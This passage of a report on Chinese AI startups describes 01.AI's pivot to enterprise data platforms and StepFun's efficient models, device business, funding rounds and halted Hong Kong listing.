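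DeepSeek released R1, the reasoning model that made it famous, on 20 January 2025, 18 days after the transfer was announced, so R1 cannot have caused the transfer. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* that Lee conceded the race "after DeepSeek". DeepSeek's earlier price cuts may have contributed to the transfer.

Lee has since explained the decision as a business calculation. He told 宋 (2026), in *对话李开复*, that training base models is a war of resources that only a few companies can survive. He had asked himself how much money 01.AI would have to raise to come first, and how likely it was to succeed. In another interview, 企业家杂志's *放弃热门通用大模型，李开复 65 岁二次创业，道出 AI 行业真相* (2026), he said he gave up on building artificial general intelligence (AGI) because foreign competitors were spending enormous sums on chips and he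 judged that 01.AI could not win.

The company was not about to go bankrupt. Lee says a friend advised him to cut the staff to ten and live on the remaining cash for more than a decade. But that cash would have paid for very little pretraining. Morale was poor, and at the worst point a third of the desks were empty.

### Was Lee right to give up?

DeepSeek compared R1, its open-weight model, with OpenAI's best. Companies could download R1 and run it themselves, so a startup needed either a better model or something else to sell. Baichuan turned to medicine, while Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot and StepFun kept pretraining models.

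In March 2025 Lee predicted that only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would be left building large models in China, according to *彭博社对话李开复*, a page on 01.AI's website. So far he has been too pessimistic. Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in early 2026 and were each soon worth more than 100 billion yuan, and by July private investors valued Moonshot at about 330 billion yuan.

These valuations show that a Chinese startup could still raise money to train models after R1, but not that the companies can make a profit. Lee's judgement is easier to defend for 01.AI alone. It had few outside investors, and the largest of them was developing a competing family of models, Qwen.

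### What 01.AI sells now

01.AI customises Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek, Qwen and Zhipu's GLM, and connects them to a customer's data. In 2025 Lee compared DeepSeek to the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, and said 01.AI would supply the rest. The company's platform lets customers run a model on their own machines, fine-tune it, search internal documents and build agents.

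Lee now calls 01.AI the Chinese Palantir, after the American company that combines data for governments and large businesses. He borrows Palantir's idea of an "ontology", a map of an organisation that records who reports to whom, which data matter and who decides what. Lee argues that a model without this map is like a clever new graduate who knows nothing about the firm.

The main product is "Boss AI", which combines scattered company data so senior managers can ask questions about it. Lee uses a version called Kaifu AI inside 01.AI. It analyzes meeting records, identifies key employees and flags for him anyone who may be about to leave.

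Lee sells to chief executives rather than technology departments because he thinks only the person in charge can reorganise a company around AI. 01.AI also has a joint venture with the Thai conglomerate CP Group that uses AI on chicken farms.

Governments are the other large market. In Wuhan and Neijiang, 01.AI supplies a platform for building agents, installs it on local machines and promotes it to local companies. Abroad, Lee sells "sovereign AI" to countries that don't want to depend on foreign technology. He sits on Kazakhstan's council for AI development, and his staff are helping to build the country's AI systems. About half of 01.AI's revenue comes from outside China.

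### Orders, revenue and the planned listing

01.AI has published more about its orders (what customers have promised to pay) than about its revenue (what it has earned by delivering the work).

| Period | Orders (yuan) | Revenue (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Not published | More than 100 million |
| 2025 | About 500 million | 250 million, audited |
| 2026, to May | More than 1.5 billion | Not published |

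The 2025 and 2026 figures come from a speech Lee gave to staff, which the technology site 虎嗅网 published with its report *李开复内部讲话* (2026). The last order figure is uncertain because the report describes it as contracts already counted, while in the speech Lee told staff that they must win 1.5 to 2 billion yuan of contracts by the end of the year. Lee expected 01.AI to break even in one quarter of 2027, so it was presumably still losing money.

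Lee plans to list the company in Hong Kong in 2027, after one more private funding round. 01.AI first has to dismantle its offshore holding structure, according to 信報's *IPO丨AI六小虎零一萬物謀明年香港上市*. In October 2026, state-backed investors from Hangzhou and its Linping district agreed to invest hundreds of millions of yuan, as TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026) reported. In return, 01.AI is moving its headquarters from Beijing to Linping and will build a centre there to help businesses adopt AI.

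*一个AI时代的旧神，换个马甲就能赚钱？*, a July 2026 column in 虎嗅网, argues that customers are really buying the reputation of Lee, the company's chief salesman, and warns that those who come for him may not stay for the product. It also compares 01.AI with an earlier generation of Chinese AI companies that won large custom projects and then waited years for payment. One of them, SenseTime, lost 4.3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 3.8 billion.

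Lee's figures support the first criticism. He says he met more than a hundred chief executives in a year, and that 10 to 15 percent of such approaches lead to a sale. That suggests only 10 to 20 customers from a year of his personal effort. He responds to the second criticism by saying that AI has made custom work much faster, and that a usable product now takes between a day and two months. Revenue for 2026 will be a better test of this than the gap between orders and revenue in 2025, because a fast-growing company will always have signed more work than it has finished.

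### Lee on AI risk and on competition with the United States

Lee's recent comments on risk are mostly about work and responsibility. At an investment fair in September 2026, he said that agents can help managers spot dangers and weigh evidence, but that people must make the final judgement because AI cannot bear responsibility, according to IT之家's *李开复：AI 没有办法承担责任* (2026). He also expects AI to replace middle managers who only pass on information. Boss AI is meant to do some of those managers' work, but Lee told his staff that he wants 01.AI to offer new paths to white-collar workers displaced by AI.

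When it trained its own models, 01.AI had a safety programme called RAISE. Its engineers filtered harmful text out of the pretraining data and fine-tuned the models on examples of hate speech, self-harm, crime and simulated attacks by users. Now that 01.AI starts from other companies' models, it controls only the stages after pretraining, such as fine-tuning.

In December 2024, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance published voluntary safety commitments. Seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed at first. The signatories promise to set up risk management teams, test their models by attacking them, protect data and infrastructure, and be open about what their models can and cannot do. It is unclear whether 01.AI, StepFun or Langboat signed.

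Lee estimates that Chinese open-weight models are six to twelve months behind the leading American ones. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’*, that the United States is far ahead in breakthroughs, but that Americans misunderstand what Chinese companies want. He thinks these companies care more about profit than about being first to AGI, publish their models because of market competition rather than government orders, and would be frugal even without US chip controls.

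This describes 01.AI since 2025 quite well. It fits DeepSeek less well, because DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that he did not care about the price war and was focused on AGI. The state is also more involved than Lee suggests. Investors with government ties took part in more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025, and 01.AI had announced state funding two weeks before Lee's interview appeared.

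## How has StepFun stayed in the model race, and what does it depend on?

StepFun has kept training its own models by making them cheap to run and by raising far more money than Langboat or 01.AI, including over 20 billion yuan (almost $3 billion) in 2026. Its newest flagship, Step 5, came out on 1 December 2026. The company relies on Nvidia chips, on phone and car makers as customers, and on investors including Shanghai's government. Its ties to Shanghai became a problem the week Step 5 came out, when Reuters reported that StepFun had halted its plan to list in Hong Kong.

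### A late start

When StepFun looked for its first investors in 2023, another startup, Light Year, had already taken much of the available money, as Cheng recounts in *As AI consolidates, what makes StepFun worth a RMB 5 billion raise?* The first round therefore relied on the founders' personal contacts. Jiang said he had waited until the company could build models with a trillion parameters. StepFun trained its first model, the 100-billion-parameter Step-1, in two months at the first attempt. A version called Step-1V could also interpret images. The trillion-parameter Step-2, a mixture-of-experts model, followed in July 2024.

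That year several competitors spent hundreds of millions of yuan a quarter advertising their chatbots. StepFun refused to do the same, reasoning that more users would mean bigger losses and that users' conversations were not much use for training. Investors kept asking why, and Cheng describes the 2024 funding round as the company's hardest. StepFun's chatbot never became popular, and in March 2026 it was not among China's ten most used AI apps.

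### How Step-3 makes each token cheaper

Step-3, released in July 2025, has 321 billion parameters, of which 5 billion interpret images and 38 billion are active for each token of text. Its paper, *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), is about the cost of generating tokens and has little on the quality of the model's answers.

For every new token, the chip has to fetch the stored K and V vectors of all earlier tokens from memory. When it serves many users at once, it can read the model's parameters once and use them for everyone's next token, but it still has to fetch each conversation's vectors separately.

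Two things limit the speed of attention, and the slower one decides it:

time ≥ max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes read ÷ bytes per second)

Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, can do 591 operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Attention in the largest version of Alibaba's Qwen3 needs only 32 operations per byte, so an H800 computing it spends most of its time waiting for data.

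StepFun's engineers reduced the amount of stored data. An attention layer runs many parallel lookups, called heads, and each head has its own Q vector. Step-3 has 64 heads per layer, and they all share one K vector and one V vector of 256 numbers each. At one byte per number, each token takes up 512 bytes per layer and about 31 kilobytes across all 61 layers. A conversation of 8,192 tokens needs 256 megabytes.

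Having so many wide heads keeps attention expressive, but calculating their Q vectors would normally take a 7,168 × 16,384 matrix, or 117 million parameters per layer. The engineers replaced it with two smaller matrices with a shared dimension of 2,048, which together have 48 million parameters. They call the design multi-matrix factorization attention.

| Model | Data read per token (megabytes) | Attention operations per token (billions) | Operations per byte |
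|---|---|---|---|
| Step-3 | 256 | 33 | 128 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 288 | 147 | 512 |
| Qwen3 235B | 789 | 25 | 32 |

These figures are for a text of about 8,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3 stores almost as little as Step-3 but does more than four times as much arithmetic to use what it has stored. That suits the H800, but on weaker chips, such as Huawei's Ascend 910B, the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck. If every chip ran at full speed, attention on an H800 would cost 4.8 cents per million tokens for Step-3 and 5.4 cents for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 4.3 cents and 11.3 cents on a 910B. Step-3's advantage is therefore largest on the chips that Chinese companies can buy most easily.

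### Separate chips for attention and experts

The other part of each layer is the feed-forward network, which contains the experts. It has most of the parameters but stores nothing about individual conversations, so it runs best when a chip processes tokens from thousands of users together. Attention needs more memory as conversations get longer. If both run on the same chips, long conversations limit how many users the chips can serve at once, and the experts don't get enough tokens to keep the chips busy.

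StepFun runs attention on one group of chips and the feed-forward networks, including the experts, on another. For each layer, the attention chips compute attention and send the results to the second group, which applies the experts and sends its results back. The attention chips then start on the next layer. The system divides the conversations into three batches, so that one can be in attention while another is in the experts and the third is moving between the two groups.

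StepFun's target is 20 tokens per second for each user, or 50 milliseconds per token. Each of the three stages gets a third of that time, or about 272 microseconds for each of the 61 layers. The engineers wrote their own networking software because existing tools could not reliably meet that limit.

In the main test, 16 chips handled attention and 16 handled the experts for 6,144 conversations at once. When the engineers doubled the average conversation length, they had to add only 16 attention chips.

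| System | Chips | Average length (tokens) | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek's own test | 128 | 4,096 | 2,324 |
| Step-3, 16-bit attention | 40 | 4,096 | 3,321 |
| Step-3, 8-bit attention | 32 | 4,096 | 4,039 |
| Step-3, 8-bit attention | 48 | 8,192 | 2,643 |

In StepFun's headline comparison, Step-3 generates 4,039 tokens per second on each chip, 1.74 times DeepSeek-V3's 2,324. If a chip costs the same per hour in both cases, each Step-3 token costs 58 percent as much. At the paper's estimated price of $2 an hour for an H800, a million tokens cost 13.8 cents with Step-3 and 23.9 cents with DeepSeek-V3.

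Step-3's advantage is smaller in a fairer comparison. DeepSeek used 16-bit attention, which is slower. With the same setting, Step-3 generated 3,321 tokens per second, which makes it 30 percent cheaper instead of 42 percent. Step-3 also has only about half as many total parameters as DeepSeek's model. StepFun's engineers estimate that a version with over 600 billion parameters and 16-bit attention would generate about 2,880 tokens per second, which would still be 19 percent cheaper. They took DeepSeek's figure from its published data and did not run both models on the same machines, so differences in hardware and tuning could explain some of the gap.

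### The alliance with Chinese chipmakers

When StepFun announced Step-3, it also formed an alliance with Chinese chipmakers, including Huawei and Enflame, to adapt models and chips to each other. Step-3's design makes this easier because attention and the experts can run on different kinds of chip. StepFun also published its networking software, which has an interface for adding new kinds of chip.

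But the Step-3 paper gives speeds for Nvidia chips and only calculated figures for the Ascend 910B. StepFun also trained its next main model on 4,096 Nvidia H800s, according to *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026). The alliance may help StepFun's customers run its models on Chinese chips, but there is less evidence that StepFun can train a flagship model without Nvidia.

### Step 3.5 Flash

StepFun made its next model smaller. Step 3.5 Flash, released in February 2026, has 196 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they fit in a workstation with 128 gigabytes of memory. Only 11 billion are active for each token, so training on about 18 trillion tokens of text took roughly 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, only about twice as many as 01.AI needed for Yi-34B.

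The engineers designed the model for agents, which read a lot of material and then work through many short steps, so speed matters. They replaced Step-3's attention design with one in which attention covers only the last 512 tokens in three of every four layers, an approach similar to Yi-Lightning's. In tests on a smaller model, using full attention in every layer took almost three times as much attention computation. The mixed layout lowered the average score from 33.2 to 32.5, and adding more attention heads raised it to 32.9.

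Step 3.5 Flash also has three small extra modules that predict the tokens after the next one. The main model checks these predictions together and keeps those consistent with its own, which is faster than generating one token at a time. In its first week on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, Step 3.5 Flash generated about 170 tokens per second.

During training, the outputs of one or two experts in the last layers grew enormously while the rest stayed normal. This was hard to see because the training loss (the average error in predicting the next token) hardly changed. The engineers found the problem by comparing the largest expert output in each layer with the median, and fixed it by capping the values inside the experts.

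StepFun also changed the reinforcement learning stage, in which the model attempts problems and is trained to favor whatever earned a reward. A fast copy of the model generates the attempts, and its probabilities differ slightly from those of the copy being trained. Developers usually correct for this by scaling each update by the ratio of the two probabilities, but this makes training erratic when answers are long. StepFun instead discards tokens and whole attempts for which the probabilities differ too much, and uses the rest without scaling.

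StepFun reports that the model solved 51 percent of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, and considers it on par with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Step 3.7 Flash followed in late May 2026. It can also read charts, documents and app screens, according to 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026).

### What happened to Step 4?

Zhu said in July 2026 that Step 4 would follow soon, but StepFun's next flagship was Step 5. The company does not seem to have explained why it skipped the number. Four sounds like "death" in Chinese, and companies often avoid it.

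StepFun released a preview of Step 5 on 20 September. The model has 600 billion parameters, 27 billion of them active, and can take in a million tokens at once. *Step 5 Preview*, by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives it 44 on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, and ranks it 25th of 200 models. The model was cheap per token but used 160 million tokens on the index, against a median of 90 million.

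The final version scored 40 in December, an improvement on the preview. The preview's earlier score was higher, but the firm has since changed the index, and the preview scores 29 on the new one, according to Faisal (2026), in *StepFun Ships Step 5, a 600B-Parameter Model*. 爱范儿's *国产大模型再迎新进展！阶跃 Step 5 发布，智能与效率同步提升* (2026) reports that Step 5 also needs 53 percent fewer tokens per task than the preview, which cuts the cost of a task by 36 percent.

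StepFun advertises Step 5 as the best model in the world with a known size of less than a trillion parameters. This claim excludes the leading American companies' models, because those companies don't publish their models' sizes. Step 5 is a competitive Chinese model at a low price, but it is not at the frontier.

The openness of the new models is less clear. StepFun promised to publish the preview's parameters on 15 October, according to 凤凰网科技's *阶跃发布旗舰模型Step 5 Preview* (2026), but there is no clear confirmation that it did. The final version's parameters were still unavailable on 2 December.

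### What StepFun discloses about safety testing

StepFun's technical reports contain very little about safety testing. The Step-3 paper is about running costs and doesn't mention safety testing. The Step 3.5 Flash report has sections on architecture, training, evaluation and limitations, but none on safety. By contrast, 01.AI described its safety programme in its Yi report.

StepFun has presumably at least checked its models for banned content to register them for public use. But outsiders can't tell whether it has tested them for help with cyberattacks or weapons, or for deceptive behaviour.

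Such tests matter more as the models become able to work alone for long periods. StepFun's *阶跃发布旗舰模型 Step 5 Preview* (2026) describes a test in which the preview had 24 hours to speed up a program that does attention calculations on an Nvidia chip. After about 22 hours, the program ran slightly faster than one that Claude Opus 5 had produced. In another test, the preview had 24 hours to improve a small Qwen model by choosing and adjusting its training data. The Qwen model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 53.3 to 60 percent. That is a gain of only two problems out of 30, but the preview was doing part of an AI researcher's job.

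### Why phones and cars?

StepFun chose devices after ruling out the usual ways of making money from models. Few Chinese consumers pay for subscriptions. Selling access by the token means competing on price with the big cloud companies. Custom projects, the business 01.AI chose, depend on personal relationships and are hard to repeat.

A phone maker that has built a model into its operating system can't switch to another as easily as a developer who buys tokens can. StepFun works with Oppo, Honor and ZTE, and says more than 42 million phones use its models, nearly 20 million times a day. Its device business, measured by agents' requests to its models, grew almost 170 percent over three quarters of 2025, according to 节点财经's *阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (2026). StepFun also works with Geely on voice assistants and other dashboard software for cars, and aimed to reach a million vehicles in 2026.

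Some of StepFun's models run on the device itself. In December 2025 the company published a 4-billion-parameter model that operates phone apps by looking at the screen. In July 2026 it launched Step Edge, a family of small models for phones and cars, as IT之家's *阶跃星辰端侧模型全家桶 Step Edge 登场，面向手机、汽车等终端场景* (2026) reported.

StepFun's business is still small. It had revenue of about 500 million yuan in 2025 and expected 1.2 billion in 2026. Its 2025 revenue was about twice 01.AI's, but StepFun also has to pay for training flagship models. Even if all the 2025 revenue had come from those 42 million phones, it would have been only 12 yuan (about $1.70) per phone.

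StepFun also announced its own phone, the STEPX Neo, in July 2026, with an operating system built around an AI agent. Making a phone gives StepFun full control over how its models work on it, which Oppo or Honor would not allow. But it also makes StepFun a competitor of the companies that distribute its models.

### Yin Qi's arrival and two large funding rounds

In January 2026, StepFun announced a funding round of more than 5 billion yuan and Yin's appointment as chairman. In 2024, Yin had paid over 2.4 billion yuan for about a fifth of a carmaker, now called Afari Technology, whose controlling shareholder is Geely. He became its chairman and moved it into driver assistance software. StepFun can now supply the models, Afari can turn them into products, and Geely can put them in its cars. One StepFun executive compared the company to "China's xAI plus Tesla", referring to two of Elon Musk's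 companies.

Yin's caution comes partly from his time at Megvii, which raised about 14 billion yuan, lost about 15 billion, and withdrew its application to list after five and a half years. At StepFun he has tried to secure customers while the models are still in development. The arrangement gives StepFun a reliable route into cars but ties it closely to Geely. Yin also has to look after the interests of both StepFun and Afari when they do business with each other.

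In May StepFun was close to completing an even larger round of nearly $2.5 billion, according to *StepFun to Raise Nearly USD2.5 Billion* (Lv, 2026). Many of the investors make hardware. Huaqin and Longcheer are the two largest companies that design and build phones for other brands, OmniVision makes camera sensors, and ZTE already used StepFun's models. 节点财经 takes their investment as a sign that the device strategy is working. It does show that they want access to the technology, but they are also potential customers, so their investment is weaker evidence of success than money from investors seeking only a return.

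StepFun already had government backing in 2024, when Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment joined its funding round along with Tencent. Cheng also lists the Hong Kong government's investment company in that round, but 鉅亨網 describes the company's May 2026 investment as its first in StepFun.

### The halted listing

StepFun had been preparing to list for most of the year. In April 2026 it became a joint-stock company and dismantled its offshore holding structure so that its mainland company could list directly in Hong Kong. On 8 June the Wall Street Journal reported that StepFun might file that day at a valuation of up to $12 billion, according to 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026). That was less than the market value of either Zhipu or MiniMax, but still about 68 times StepFun's expected revenue for 2026. No filing seems to have become public, though Hong Kong lets some technology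 companies file confidentially.

On 4 December Reuters reported that StepFun had halted its plan to list in Hong Kong after the authorities put Shanghai's Communist Party chief, Chen Jining, under investigation. Infinigence AI, which supplies computing infrastructure for AI, also halted its listing. Shanghai's state investors back both companies, according to 联合早报's *陈吉宁落马后 阶跃星辰和无问芯穹据报暂停赴港上市* (2026). Officials are widening their review of technology investments that Chen supported. Reuters did not establish any wrongdoing by StepFun.

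StepFun can probably keep training models without a listing for now, since this year it raised about 40 times its 2025 revenue. But it has not published its losses, so it is hard to say how long the money will last. If the review takes a long time, StepFun may have to go back to private investors, who would have to judge the political risk as well as the models.
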